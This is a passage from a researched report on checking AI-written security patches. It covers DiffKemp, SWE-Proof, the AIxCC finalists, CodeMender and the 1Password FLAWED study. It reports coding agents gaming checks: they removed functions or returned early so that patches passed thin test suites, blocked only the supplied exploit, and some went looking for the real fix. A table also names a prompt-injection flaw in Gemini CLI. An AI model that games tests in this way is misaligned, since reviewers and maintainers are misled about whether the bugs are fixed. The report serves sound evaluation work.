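Malík and Vojnar compared five pairs of successive Red Hat releases. Each comparison covered between 3,374 and 5,319 functions and took 7 to 14 minutes on a four-core computer, not counting compilation. For versions 7.7 and 7.8, DiffKemp classified 611 of the 798 protected functions as unchanged and 178 as changed, and gave no result for the other 9. The researchers spent a few hours per pair of releases reading the functions flagged as changed, and found at most a few in each comparison that still behaved as before.

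They also checked nine versions of musl, a standard library for C. From reading the code, they judged 889 of the 1,500 edited blocks harmless. DiffKemp wrongly flagged 29 of these, or 3.3%, and missed none of the 611 real changes.

DiffKemp was less accurate on code that had been rewritten more heavily. Of 42 recent kernel changes whose descriptions called them refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing its behaviour, 22 did change behaviour. DiffKemp flagged all 22, but it also flagged half of the 20 that didn't. The false-alarm rate for an agent's patch would therefore depend on how much code the agent had rearranged.

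More rigorous tools worked poorly on this code. LLRêve, which uses a solver to reason about whole functions, completed a comparison for only one of the 30 functions that Malík and Vojnar gave it. It crashed on many of the others and ran out of time on the rest, though the limit was only 30 seconds.

DiffKemp is fast partly because it takes shortcuts, so a result of "equal" is slightly weaker than a proof. For instance, it compares constants by name, so it would miss a change to a constant's value if the program also used the old number directly. Malík and Vojnar consider such code rare.

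On the buffer program, DiffKemp would flag all three guards, including the correct one, because each adds a branch to the old code. It cannot restrict the comparison to requests of at most 7. It is more useful for checking the rest of a patch. If an agent repairs one function and tidies ten others, DiffKemp may be able to show that most of the ten behave as before, so a reviewer can concentrate on the functions whose behavior changed.

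### What the proofs assume

Both tools reason about a model of the program, and the model can be wrong. The calculation for the buffer treats k as an ordinary whole number, so testing whether 2k + 1 is below 16 is equivalent to testing whether k is below 8. The tests are no longer equivalent if the program stores k as an unsigned 32-bit number, because 2k + 1 wraps around to 1 when k is 2,147,483,648. A guard that uses the first test would accept this request, and the program would overwrite cell 1.

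According to Hu and colleagues, the two main obstacles to formal analysis are that real programs are hard to model accurately and that the number of possible states can grow too large to check.

Programs with several threads are harder still, because the result can depend on the order in which the threads run. DiffKemp checks that both versions use the same locks in the same way, then assumes that the locks are sufficient and analyses each function as if it ran alone. If both versions lack a necessary lock, it will report them as equal. *Datalog-based Scalable Semantic Diffing of Concurrent Programs* (2018) argues that differences in how threads coordinate need their own method, which earlier comparison tools lacked.

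DiffKemp also makes assumptions about the environment. It checks that both versions make the same library and system calls, but not how the hardware or another service will respond.

Even a perfect equivalence checker would flag every successful bug fix, because a fix is meant to change behaviour. Most of the changes DiffKemp found in Red Hat's protected functions were bug and security fixes, and developers still had to judge whether the changes could break other software. Someone has to specify which differences are allowed, and DiffKemp lets users do so by defining patterns of harmless changes. Users at first had to write these patterns in LLVM's intermediate language. *Generating Code Change Patterns from C*, a 2024 master's thesis, set out to let them use C instead.

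### Specifications written by language models

A tool can derive the condition a patch must satisfy from a crash, but most bugs don't cause crashes, and for those someone has to write down what the program should do. *PatchPilot* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a repair agent and mentions "early attempts on formal verification" in its subtitle, but the agent's main results depend on tests. A model writes a test that reproduces the issue and picks the most relevant existing test files, and the agent then ranks patches by the tests they pass. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it resolved 136 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite.

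Other work from 2025 assumed that the specification was correct. *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025) describes a method in which a model proposes new versions of a suspicious line until a verifier accepts one. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports an experiment in which programmers repaired code with a proof tool, some with help from GPT-4o mini. Those without the model did as well or better on most measures, but the sample was small and the model was weak by later standards.

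Ma, Mikek and colleagues produced much stronger evidence in *SWE-Proof* (September 2026). They built formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, Matplotlib cut off part of a plot because it had calculated the plot's boundaries from only some of the points. The specification requires the bounding box to contain every point and, to rule out boxes that are too large, to have at least one point on each side.

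The proofs cover only new or modified code. For each existing function that this code calls, they rely on an *axiom* describing what the function does. The team tested these axioms with generated inputs but did not prove them. The verifiers also can't process the projects' Python code directly, so the agent writes its fix twice, once for the verifier and once as a Python patch, and three language models judge whether the two versions match.

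Ma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 with three different verifiers. The table shows the share of issues whose patches passed SWE-bench's hidden tests.

| What the agent had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Only the issue and the code | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

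A correct specification helped a lot, but one that the agent wrote itself didn't help at all. The correct specifications came from a process that had access to the developers' patch and the hidden tests, so nobody has one for a new bug. These specifications probably settle questions that the issue leaves open, such as whether a Matplotlib canvas should survive saving and loading.

#### Missing parts of the task

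Ma and colleagues had three language models look for flaws in the agent's own specifications, and only 56% passed. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of what the issue required. In the buffer program, a specification with this fault would cover one function but not a second function with the same mistake. The specifications rarely contained false axioms or excluded valid inputs.

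Proofs did little to reveal such gaps. When the agent had to verify its fix against its own specification as well as pass the hidden tests, its score fell by only about 0.1 points on average. Yet about half of the agent's specifications failed the audit when the patch resolved its issue, and 92% failed when it didn't.

The paper also argues that formal specifications catch mistakes that tests miss. When models searched for inputs on which the unaided agent's patches behaved differently from the developers', the share of tasks that passed fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. The paper describes this drop as 26.8% of the passing patches, but it is 26.8% of all 500 tasks, or about 32% of the patches that had passed. Some of the patches that behaved differently may be valid alternatives to the developers' fixes.

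The same problem affects the paper's comparison with specifications in structured English. With structured English, the agent resolved 97.8% of issues, slightly more than with formal specifications, but its score fell to 80.0% after the search for differences. With formal specifications, its score fell by only 0.9 points when it also had to prove its fix. The two drops aren't comparable, because a patch can satisfy a specification and still differ from the developers' patch in a way the specification allows.

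Formal specifications don't suit every patch. Ma and colleagues also tried 266 larger Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and could not build a specification for 22 of them with any verifier. Most of those 22 patches only renamed or moved code, and the others changed side effects that the specifications could not describe. Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues at Oracle's research laboratory had similar trouble with industrial Java code. They report in *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025) that the specification language JML could not express enough of what their programs did. Adding specifications to the code still helped models write better tests, especially for unusual inputs and errors, so even an incomplete specification can be useful.

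#### When the proof is right and the specification is wrong

A verifier can't check whether a specification matches what people wanted. For example, someone could prove that PHP's range() function never treats a decimal number as text. The proof would be valid for the guard that rejects range(9.9, '0'), even though that call should return ten numbers.

Ma and colleagues used two checks that a reviewer could also apply to an agent's specification. The old, faulty code must fail verification, and so should most copies of the correct code with one small mistake added. A specification for range() that only forbids the crash would pass the first check but fail the second if one of the mistakes changed the numbers in the list. Neither check can detect a function that the specification leaves out. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to compare the specification with the original issue and know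 which parts of the program the issue affects.

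## Accepting patches automatically: the AI Cyber Challenge and CodeMender

With each check described so far, a person still decides whether a patch goes into the program. In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), software made that decision alone. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025. In the August 2025 final, seven systems had about 143 hours to find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and their makers could not intervene.

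Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, studied the code and results of all seven finalists. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in C and Java projects. Most were new bugs modelled on old ones, so a model could not simply recall the fix. Several of the paper's authors belonged to Team Atlanta, which won the contest, and others were organisers or members of other teams.

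### What a patch was worth

A correct patch earned up to 6 points and a PoC up to 2. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline, according to *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), a finalist's report on its own system.

A patch had to address the root cause without breaking the functional tests, according to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025). Trail of Bits says that many of the challenges came with these tests, and *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) lists the test scripts among the materials that each system received.

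The systems had no access to their rivals' attacks in advance. The organisers ran each patch against every team's PoCs, so a patch that stopped its own team's attack could still fail. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that this allowed teams to reduce each other's accuracy. According to *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), the organisers also reviewed the patches by hand after the contest.

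A wrong patch lowered the system's score for that challenge. If r is the share of its submissions that were correct, the formula that fits the published penalties multiplies the score by

1 − (1 − r)⁴.

The loss is negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50%, and 13% at 40%. If a system with one confirmed PoC worth 2 points submits a patch, a correct patch earns up to 6 points, while a wrong one lowers its accuracy, r, to 50% and loses it 0.125 points. Early in a challenge, any patch with more than about a 2% chance of being right was therefore worth submitting. A maintainer would soon stop reviewing patches if only one in fifty were good.

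The larger risk came from *bundles*, in which a system declared that some combination of a patch, a PoC and a static-analysis alert concerned the same bug. A correct bundle earned up to 7 points, and an incorrect one could lose up to 7. Of the 99 bundles teams submitted, eight were wrong, seven of them because the patch failed.

Low accuracy still kept RoboDuck, built by the security company Theori, out of second place. It lost 16.3 points to the multiplier and finished third, 8.7 points behind Buttercup.

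### How Atlantis accepted a patch

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, ran ten instances of eight different agents in the final, with models that included o4-mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues describe the patching half of the system, and Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* adds details. The steps were:

1. When a new PoC arrives, Atlantis replays it on the patches it already has. If one of them stops the crash, Atlantis treats the PoC as a duplicate and does no further work on it.
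2. Otherwise, four worker machines start on the bug. Each runs several agents in turn. An agent's patch must compile, stop the PoC and pass the project's tests.
3. A worker stops as soon as one of its agents produces a patch that passes.
4. The main machine applies the patch again and replays the attack, this time with the organisers' own scripts. The agents' checks take shortcuts to save time, such as reusing old build results, and a shortcut can hide a failure.
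5. Atlantis tests the patch against its other PoCs. If the new patch also stops every attack that an earlier patch was meant to stop, it replaces the earlier one.
6. Atlantis submits the patch, usually in a bundle with the PoC.

Step 3 favours speed over quality. During development, Kim and colleagues saw some agents finish quickly by removing a function or returning from it early. These patches passed whenever the project had few tests. If all the agents had raced each other, the fastest and least reliable would often have won, so the team put the agents with the best record first in each queue. The team also told the agents not to remove functionality unless the code was malicious.

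One risk of step 5 is that an agent can produce a sprawling patch that stops several unrelated attacks, and Atlantis will select it over a set of smaller patches that a maintainer could review separately.

### How Buttercup differed

Buttercup, from the security company Trail of Bits, divided the work among four agents. One looked for the root cause, one chose a strategy, one wrote the patch, and one studied failed attempts and advised the others. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's technical report, says that Buttercup used cheaper models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

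Atlantis and Buttercup differed mainly in when they used their PoCs. Atlantis replayed a single PoC while an agent was still editing and kept the rest as a fresh test of the finished patch. Buttercup replayed up to 15 for each sanitizer from the start. An agent that sees many attacks is less likely to write a guard as narrow as "k is not 9", but it then edits until all of them fail, so they are no longer a fresh test of the patch.

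Whenever a new PoC arrived, Buttercup recalculated the smallest set of patches that would stop every known attack and submitted any it had not already sent. It had no model to judge finished patches and did not fuzz the patched program.

The table shows how five of the finalists checked their patches and how many the organisers accepted. It leaves out duplicates.

| System | PoCs replayed before submission | Further checks | Patches judged | Correct |
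|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | all | a model judges the fix | 37 | 31 (83.8%) |
| Buttercup | up to 15 per sanitizer | none | 24 | 19 (79.2%) |
| RoboDuck | all | none | 63 | 20 (31.7%) |
| FuzzingBrain | up to 5 | a model and 25 seconds of fuzzing, only for patches without a PoC | 60 | 14 (23.3%) |
| Artiphishell | up to 20 per bug | a model and 5 minutes of fuzzing | 11 | 11 (100%) |

Artiphishell's perfect record of 11 out of 11 is suggestive, but a system that was wrong 16% of the time would match it about one time in seven. RoboDuck replayed every PoC it had and was wrong twice as often as right. Zhang and colleagues trace most of RoboDuck's and FuzzingBrain's errors to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. Both systems also sometimes wrote patches for suspected bugs without any PoC. The table therefore can't show how much each check contributed.

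### Patches that passed and were still wrong

Shen and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the mruby case, summarize the contest study as finding that 16% to 38% of the patches from Team Atlanta and Claude Code were semantically incorrect despite passing automatic validation. The 16% and 38% figures come from different settings.

The 16% is Atlantis's error rate in the final, where the organisers rejected 6 of its 37 patches. Some of the six may have failed against a rival's PoC instead of in the manual review. The 38% comes from a laboratory test of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues gave it the PoC and crash report for each of the 63 bugs. For 53 of them, it produced a patch that compiled, stopped the PoC and passed the tests. Two experts read these 53 patches and found 20 wrong.

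Atlantis patched only the bugs it had found itself, and these may have been easier to fix. A better comparison from the same study is with MultiRetrieval, one of Atlantis's own agents, which was run alone on the same laboratory test. Of its 57 passing patches, 26 (45.6%) were wrong. The rest of the Atlantis pipeline probably removed many such errors, but no experiment separated the effect of its checks from that of its other agents and models.

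The wrong patches from the laboratory test resemble those in earlier sections. For bugs that made the document library PDFBox loop forever, agents often capped the number of iterations without fixing the cause. Another PDFBox bug let a malicious XML file make the parser load external resources. The agents' patch turned on most of the parser's protections but left out a critical one.

Some patches stopped the attack but also changed the software's normal behaviour. One for the image library libavif gave pixels at the edge of a picture the wrong colour. Another, for the archive library Commons Compress, was meant to reject links that pointed outside the target folder, but it also rewrote harmless relative links as absolute ones, which would break if a user moved the folder. A patch for systemd, which manages services on Linux, caused a memory leak by removing a call that freed memory.

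Agents made other mistakes because they lacked domain knowledge. Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, stores both the length stated in a packet, which an attacker controls, and a length it has verified. Agents used the stated length to size memory operations because the crash report contained no warning against it.

The contest also produced a good example of completeness. The proxy program shadowsocks had five buffer overflows of the same kind in one long function. Three systems recognised the pattern and fixed overflows for which they had no PoC, although two of them needed a PoC to start writing a patch.

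#### The same bugs in 2026

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the laboratory test with ten combinations of agents and models, all current in February 2026. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent had up to three attempts per bug and received the error messages from its failed attempts. The team then read all 630 patches.

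The best combinations fixed about 45 of the 63 bugs correctly, while Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 33. About 20% of the best combinations' passing patches were wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest. By December 2026, newer models had replaced all the models tested.

Altogether, 145 patches passed the automatic checks and were wrong. The reviewers could assign a patch to more than one category:

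| Fault | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom | 38 |
| Added a guard that was too weak | 28 |
| Misused a function or type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

Shen and colleagues point out that none of the contest's systems compared the program's output on ordinary inputs with the expected output. That check is the most likely to catch the largest group in the table.

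### CodeMender

Google DeepMind's CodeMender, announced in October 2025, works on real projects, where a bad patch affects users. According to The Decoder's *Google's CodeMender is designed to automatically find and fix security flaws*, the agent uses the Gemini Deep Think model and has tools for static and dynamic analysis, differential testing, fuzzing and SMT solving.

Dynamic analysis means observing a program as it runs, for instance to see which path led to a crash. Google DeepMind (2025) describes another check, in which a language model judges whether the old and new code do the same thing. If the model finds a difference, CodeMender revises the patch. Human researchers reviewed every patch before it went to a project.

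The TechRadar article *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities* reports that in its first six months CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Maintainers therefore found many of its patches acceptable, but we can't tell from this how reliable the automatic checks were without also knowing how many patches reviewers rejected.

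Google has since connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that fuzzes open-source projects continuously. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, set out the procedure, which started in July 2026 for memory errors in C and C++:

1. OSS-Fuzz finds a crash and sends the details to CodeMender with the relevant code.
2. CodeMender explores several possible causes in parallel and writes a patch.
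3. The pipeline compiles the patch in an isolated environment, confirms that the crash is gone and runs the functionality tests.
4. A Google engineer reviews the patch.
5. The project receives it with the bug report, unless its rules forbid AI-written code or it has opted out.

Kilian and Ingram give no count of patches and no error rate. Step 3 uses the same three checks that the February 2026 agents had to pass, and about a fifth of the best agents' passing patches were wrong. CodeMender's other tools may well lower that share before a patch reaches step 3, but Google has not said by how much. In step 4, a person can catch the remaining errors, but Kilian and Ingram call this review a temporary measure for the beta phase. Before dropping the review, Google could publish how often its engineers reject a patch that has passed every other check.

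### Project Glasswing and Project Daybreak

Anthropic and OpenAI started large security programmes in 2026, and both now describe patching as the bottleneck. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks. In its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says progress is now "limited by how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch" what AI finds.

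"Verify" here refers to the bug reports. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces each reported bug, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. Of the 1,752 open-source findings that reviewers had assessed, 90.6% were real. The update does not describe a comparable procedure for patches. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) reports that many partners use the model to write patches, but it also does not describe how they test them.

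Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source bugs to maintainers by then, and 75 had patches. It gives three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were recent, some projects fix bugs without announcing it, and maintainers have too much to do. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low number odd and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details.

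OpenAI launched Daybreak on 11 May, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*. Its tool Codex Security looks for a vulnerability, gathers evidence that an attacker could reach it, then writes and verifies a patch. People decide which changes to apply. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had determined that over 500,000 more were fixed.

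OpenAI doesn't explain how the software determines that a finding is fixed, or how often it is wrong. If a finding counts as fixed once a new scan no longer reports it, some of these bugs may only be hidden from the scanner. A 1% error rate would mean that 5,000 defects were recorded as fixed when they weren't.

Patch the Planet, the part of Daybreak for open-source projects, relies much more on people. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that engineers from Trail of Bits, which built Buttercup, manually review every finding before a maintainer sees it, and also develop and test the patches. The maintainers decide what to merge. The engineers use agents to search for variants of old vulnerabilities and to write the connecting code for differential tests between programs that implement the same protocol. Some of the programme's patches still led to a quarrel, which the next section covers.

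### When a second check helps

All these pipelines run several checks so that one may catch what another misses. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of bad patches. If the misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad patches get past both. If both checks miss the same patches, 20% still get through.

Most pairs fall somewhere between. Let φ be the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they coincide. The share of bad patches that pass both checks is then

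0.04 + 0.16φ.

A correlation of 0.5 lets 12% through, three times as many as the simple multiplication suggests.

Two checks can be correlated even if they have nothing in common, because some bad patches are harder to catch than others. For example, half of all bad patches might be obvious, so that both checks always catch them. If the other half are subtle and each check misses 40% of those, each check misses 20% of bad patches overall. If the two checks are independent on the subtle patches, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of all bad patches pass both, compared with 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% if the checks were independent across all bad patches.

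The 2026 experiment shows this kind of clustering. The 145 wrong patches were for only 34 of the 63 bugs. If they had been scattered at random over all 630 patches, about 58 bugs would have had at least one. Different agents made mistakes on the same bugs, and the same automatic checks missed those mistakes.

Checks can also miss the same fault because they share inputs. Replaying a PoC and fuzzing briefly from that PoC both test behaviour close to one attack, so both are likely to miss a fault elsewhere in the program. Step 4 of Atlantis's procedure, which replays an attack with the organisers' scripts, is an extreme case. It can expose a faulty build, but it will almost never catch a patch that is wrong for some other input.

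Models can also share a misunderstanding. Many agents trusted a Wireshark packet's reported length. A reviewing model that makes the same mistake will probably approve their patches, and any tests it writes may rest on the same assumption. Using a reviewing model from a different company might help a little, but the agents that made this mistake ran on different companies' models.

A check's miss rate also stops applying once the agent sees the results and edits the patch until it passes. A pipeline therefore needs at least one check whose results the agent never sees. In the contest, the rivals' PoCs served this purpose.

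Two checks that tend to miss different bad patches can catch more of them than two independent checks. For the 16-cell buffer, variants of the attack expose the guard "k is not 9", and ordinary requests expose "k below 7". Each test misses the patch that the other catches, so φ is negative and the two tests together reject both patches.

Another option is to compare several patches for the same bug. Team Atlanta gave a model all the candidates that had passed the automatic checks and asked it to choose one. On bugs where at least one candidate was wrong, its choices were nearly always better than any single agent's. A clean repair tends to stand out next to a patch that only suppresses the crash. Three candidates were enough. Adding more didn't reliably help, perhaps because the additional agents failed on the same bugs, and choosing among candidates can't help when all of them are wrong.

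Adding checks also means rejecting more good patches. If each of six checks wrongly rejects 5% of them, and these errors are independent, the six together reject 26%.

A team can measure how much two checks' misses overlap by running both on patches that reviewers have already judged wrong and counting how many pass both. The best patches for choosing the next check are those that a pipeline accepted and a person later rejected. A new check that catches few of these adds little, even if it scores well on its own.

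## Six hard vulnerabilities: 1Password's study and the dispute over it

On 6 August 2026, 1Password, which sells a password manager and other security products, published FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"), a study of AI-generated patches for six serious vulnerabilities. Two models wrote 6,480 patches. By the study's grading, 26% of the patches that counted fixed the vulnerability without doing other damage. Trail of Bits, whose patch for the web server freenginx the study had faulted, was among those who soon criticized it. 1Password published a revised version on 26 October.

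### Choosing the vulnerabilities

For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the August version of the paper, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six severe vulnerabilities that open-source projects had already fixed. Each fix had to touch several files, functions or code paths, and the vulnerabilities had to be new enough that the models would not have seen the fixes in training. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026.

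| Software | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | gain higher privileges from an ordinary account |
| Google Chrome | escape the sandbox that isolates web pages |
| Spring AI | run code on the server without logging in |
| Exim, a mail server | run code on the server without logging in |
| ActiveMQ, a message broker | run code on the server after logging in |
| Gemini CLI, a coding agent | run code by hiding instructions in text the agent reads |

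In the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet explains that the team wanted flaws urgent enough that a defender would turn to a language model.

### Three modes, nine prompts and five grades

The models were ChatGPT 5.5, running in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code. Newer models had replaced both by December 2026. Each model worked in three modes: writing a patch in one shot, improving it with the help of a validator, and exploring freely. The nine prompts for each vulnerability differed in tone, instructions, and the amount and accuracy of the information they gave the agent. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination of mode and prompt, producing 3 × 9 × 20 = 540 patches per vulnerability.

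An attempt went through four steps:

1. The agent received the code and a prompt in an isolated container. In some setups it also had a script that reproduced the attack.
2. A model read the transcript to see whether the agent had gone looking for the project's real fix. This check flagged 400 attempts, and the team left them out of the results because copying would inflate the success rate.
3. The model that wrote the patch graded it in a fresh conversation, and the other model graded it too.
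4. The team averaged the two grades and passed disagreements between the models to human reviewers.

The remaining 6,080 patches fall into five graded classes. 1Password's revised blog post, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), gives the share of patches in each of the first two classes and a combined 53.9% for the other three. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks that total down by class.

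| Class | Original vulnerability | Other effects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | fixed | none | 26.0% |
| S2 | fixed | unwanted changes in behaviour | 20.1% |
| S3 | not fixed | no new vulnerability | 49.3% |
| S4 | fixed | new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| S5 | not fixed | new vulnerability | 2.2% |

An S1 patch is complete and preserves behaviour. For the 16-cell buffer, the guard "k below 7" would be in S2 because it rejects a valid request, and "k is not 9" would be in S3.

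The clean share (S1) was 31% when the prompt contained only vetted, correct guidance, and 15% when the guidance was wrong about the cause or the fix. 山下 (2026), in a Japanese report on the revised paper, *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, adds that 24.7% of patches were clean when the prompt suggested no fix, and 7.4% when it suggested a plausible wrong one. Wrong suggestions therefore lowered the clean share much more than correct guidance raised it. Some agents followed the wrong suggestion even after finding evidence against it through their own tool calls. A team that passes bug reports straight to an agent should therefore consider removing any proposed fix that nobody has checked.

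### Spring AI: escaping the input

Spring AI is a library for building language models into Java programs. It evaluates some expressions in a small language called SpEL, which can call Java code, so it is dangerous if an attacker can write part of an expression.

Suppose a program lets users search by city and builds the search condition as text. For the input Paris, it evaluates

city == 'Paris'

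If the input contains a quotation mark, the quoted string ends early, and the evaluator treats whatever comes next as part of the expression. An attacker can put a call to Java code there, and the server will run it.

Both models often *escaped* selected characters, marking them so that the evaluator reads them as ordinary text. This stops the attack in the proof of concept. But the evaluator can still run any code it receives, so the server is safe only if the escaping covers every dangerous character everywhere outside text enters an expression. In the example, the program might also let users choose which field to search. The field name isn't in quotation marks, so an attacker who controls it can add code without using a quotation mark. Escaping has the same weakness as Roundcube's blocklist.

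A correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one. An attacker may still get text into the expression, but can no longer use it to run code on the server.

According to 1Password, more than a third of the patches in S1 and S2 were weak because they blocked a path to the dangerous operation but left the operation in place. If such patches were equally common in both classes, at most about 17% of all patches were both clean and robust.

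### Trail of Bits and the 86%

Trail of Bits replied on 15 September with a post called *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. The company objects that the 26% is an average over conditions no sensible team would choose, and it reanalyses the published data to show this.

The first complaint is that the average depends heavily on which six vulnerabilities were chosen, since the clean share ranged from 3% to 60% across them. Trail of Bits puts the standard error at about nine percentage points. With only six values, that gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 49%, which thousands of patches for the same six vulnerabilities can't narrow. Even this interval assumes the six were drawn at random from some larger group.

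Two of the nine prompts told the agent to apply a wrong fix, and these account for 22% of the data. It is fair to criticize the headline figure for including them, but leaving them out doesn't change it much. If 15% of those patches were clean, the share of clean patches for the other seven prompts would be about 29%.

Agents could not build or run code in one of the three modes, which supplied 36% of the data. Trail of Bits does not report the share of clean patches for each mode, but even if that mode produced none, the share in the other two would be only about 41%. No one measured the effect of reasoning effort, which was left at the defaults of medium for ChatGPT 5.5 and high for Opus 4.8.

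Trail of Bits also found that the instructions conflicted with the grading. Agents with a proof of concept were told to stop once their patch defeated it, but the graders then looked for other ways to reach the flaw. This was not a fair test of whether those agents could find every path, but the results still help show whether it is safe to stop once the proof of concept no longer works.

Trail of Bits then kept only the attempts in which the agent could run code and had not been told to apply a wrong fix. Of these 3,067 patches, 2,634 (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. Trail of Bits cautions that blocking the exploit doesn't establish a complete repair. Le and colleagues ran developers' tests on patches that had stopped the attack and found that the gap between the two can be wide. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, quotes Le's team as calling a patch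 that only blocks the crash "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it leads people to think the problem is solved.

The 86% and 26% figures are compatible. The study graded about 1,580 of the 6,080 patches (26%) as clean. Even if all of those were in Trail of Bits' subset, the 2,634 patches that blocked the exploit, about 1,050 patches in that subset (40%) would not be clean.

### Can a model grade a patch by reading it?

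All of this depends on how the patches were graded, which is the main point of Davi Ottenheimer's polemical flyingpenguin post, *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026). The models under test graded their own patches and each other's, so neither would catch a mistake that both tend to make.

Copy Fail is the clearest example. The kernel maintainers' first fix contained an *off-by-one error*, a limit or count that is wrong by one, which they corrected one commit later. The guard "k is below 9" would be the same kind of error in the 16-cell buffer. FLAWED's graders had instructions to treat the first fix as correct, and they did not have the correction. The error appeared in 248 generated patches, and the graders caught it in 24 of them.

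The researchers found this themselves by comparing each rewritten function with the corrected code, without using a model. Adding the 224 missed cases would raise the share of patches with a new vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%. The models grading the patches were comparing them with a faulty reference answer, so the missed cases reflect that error more than how well models read code.

That excuse does not apply to the graders' mistakes on the Chrome flaw, a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. Around 40% of the patches with the right general design only moved the flaw into a callback, a function that the program runs later, and the graders marked many of these patches as clean.

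Both errors, which Ottenheimer cites as proof that the headline is false, made the models look better than they were, so correcting them would push the clean share below 26%. Trail of Bits found one error that made the models look worse: in 8% of the verdicts on ActiveMQ, an intended change in behaviour was counted as a regression. ActiveMQ supplied about a sixth of the data, so reversing all those verdicts would add little more than one percentage point to the overall clean share.

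People on the team also graded some of the patches. They agreed with a model's grade of its own patch as follows:

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Did the patch fix the original vulnerability? | 87.7% |
| Did it introduce new bugs? | 70.5% |
| Which of the five classes does it belong in? | 65.9% |

The two models also put 36.8% of the patches in different classes. Ottenheimer concludes that the graders were wrong one time in three. That may be too harsh, because the pipeline sends human reviewers the patches on which the models disagree. If many of the reviewed patches were chosen for that reason, agreement on the rest would be higher. Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either: the five developers all agreed on only 118 of 189 patches. Still, a pipeline that relied on such a grader to detect side effects would often be wrong.

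Other results suggest that a model's accuracy depends on the question it is given. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, models that judged whether finished code was correct did barely better than guessing. Models did much better in SWE-ABS, where they only had to decide whether an altered patch behaved differently from the developers' patch. Work in 2026 on *agentic code reasoning* also has a model decide, without running any code, whether two patches do the same thing. Such a comparison gives the model something definite to check. But it requires a reference patch, which a new vulnerability doesn't have, and the reference can be wrong, as it was in Copy Fail.

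1Password asked the companies whose models it had tested for advice. Anthropic recommended checking patches by running them instead of inspecting them, and keeping domain experts as the final reviewers for now. Trail of Bits published a set of instructions for agents that takes the same approach:

1. Write a check that fails on the vulnerable code and passes on the patched code.
2. Test at least one other route to the same failure, such as a different caller or the code that cleans up afterwards.
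3. Compare behaviour that should have stayed the same, and run the project's tests, a sanitizer or a short fuzzing session.
4. Count a failed build or a missing dependency as inconclusive.

Step 2 would catch an agent that had only blocked the supplied exploit, if it picked the right route. Trail of Bits wrote the instructions after the patches it reports on, and gives no results for the instructions yet.

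### How often people get it wrong

FLAWED has no human baseline, as Ottenheimer points out, so the 26% success rate is hard to interpret. Two other sources give a rough idea of how often people fail on security fixes in general.

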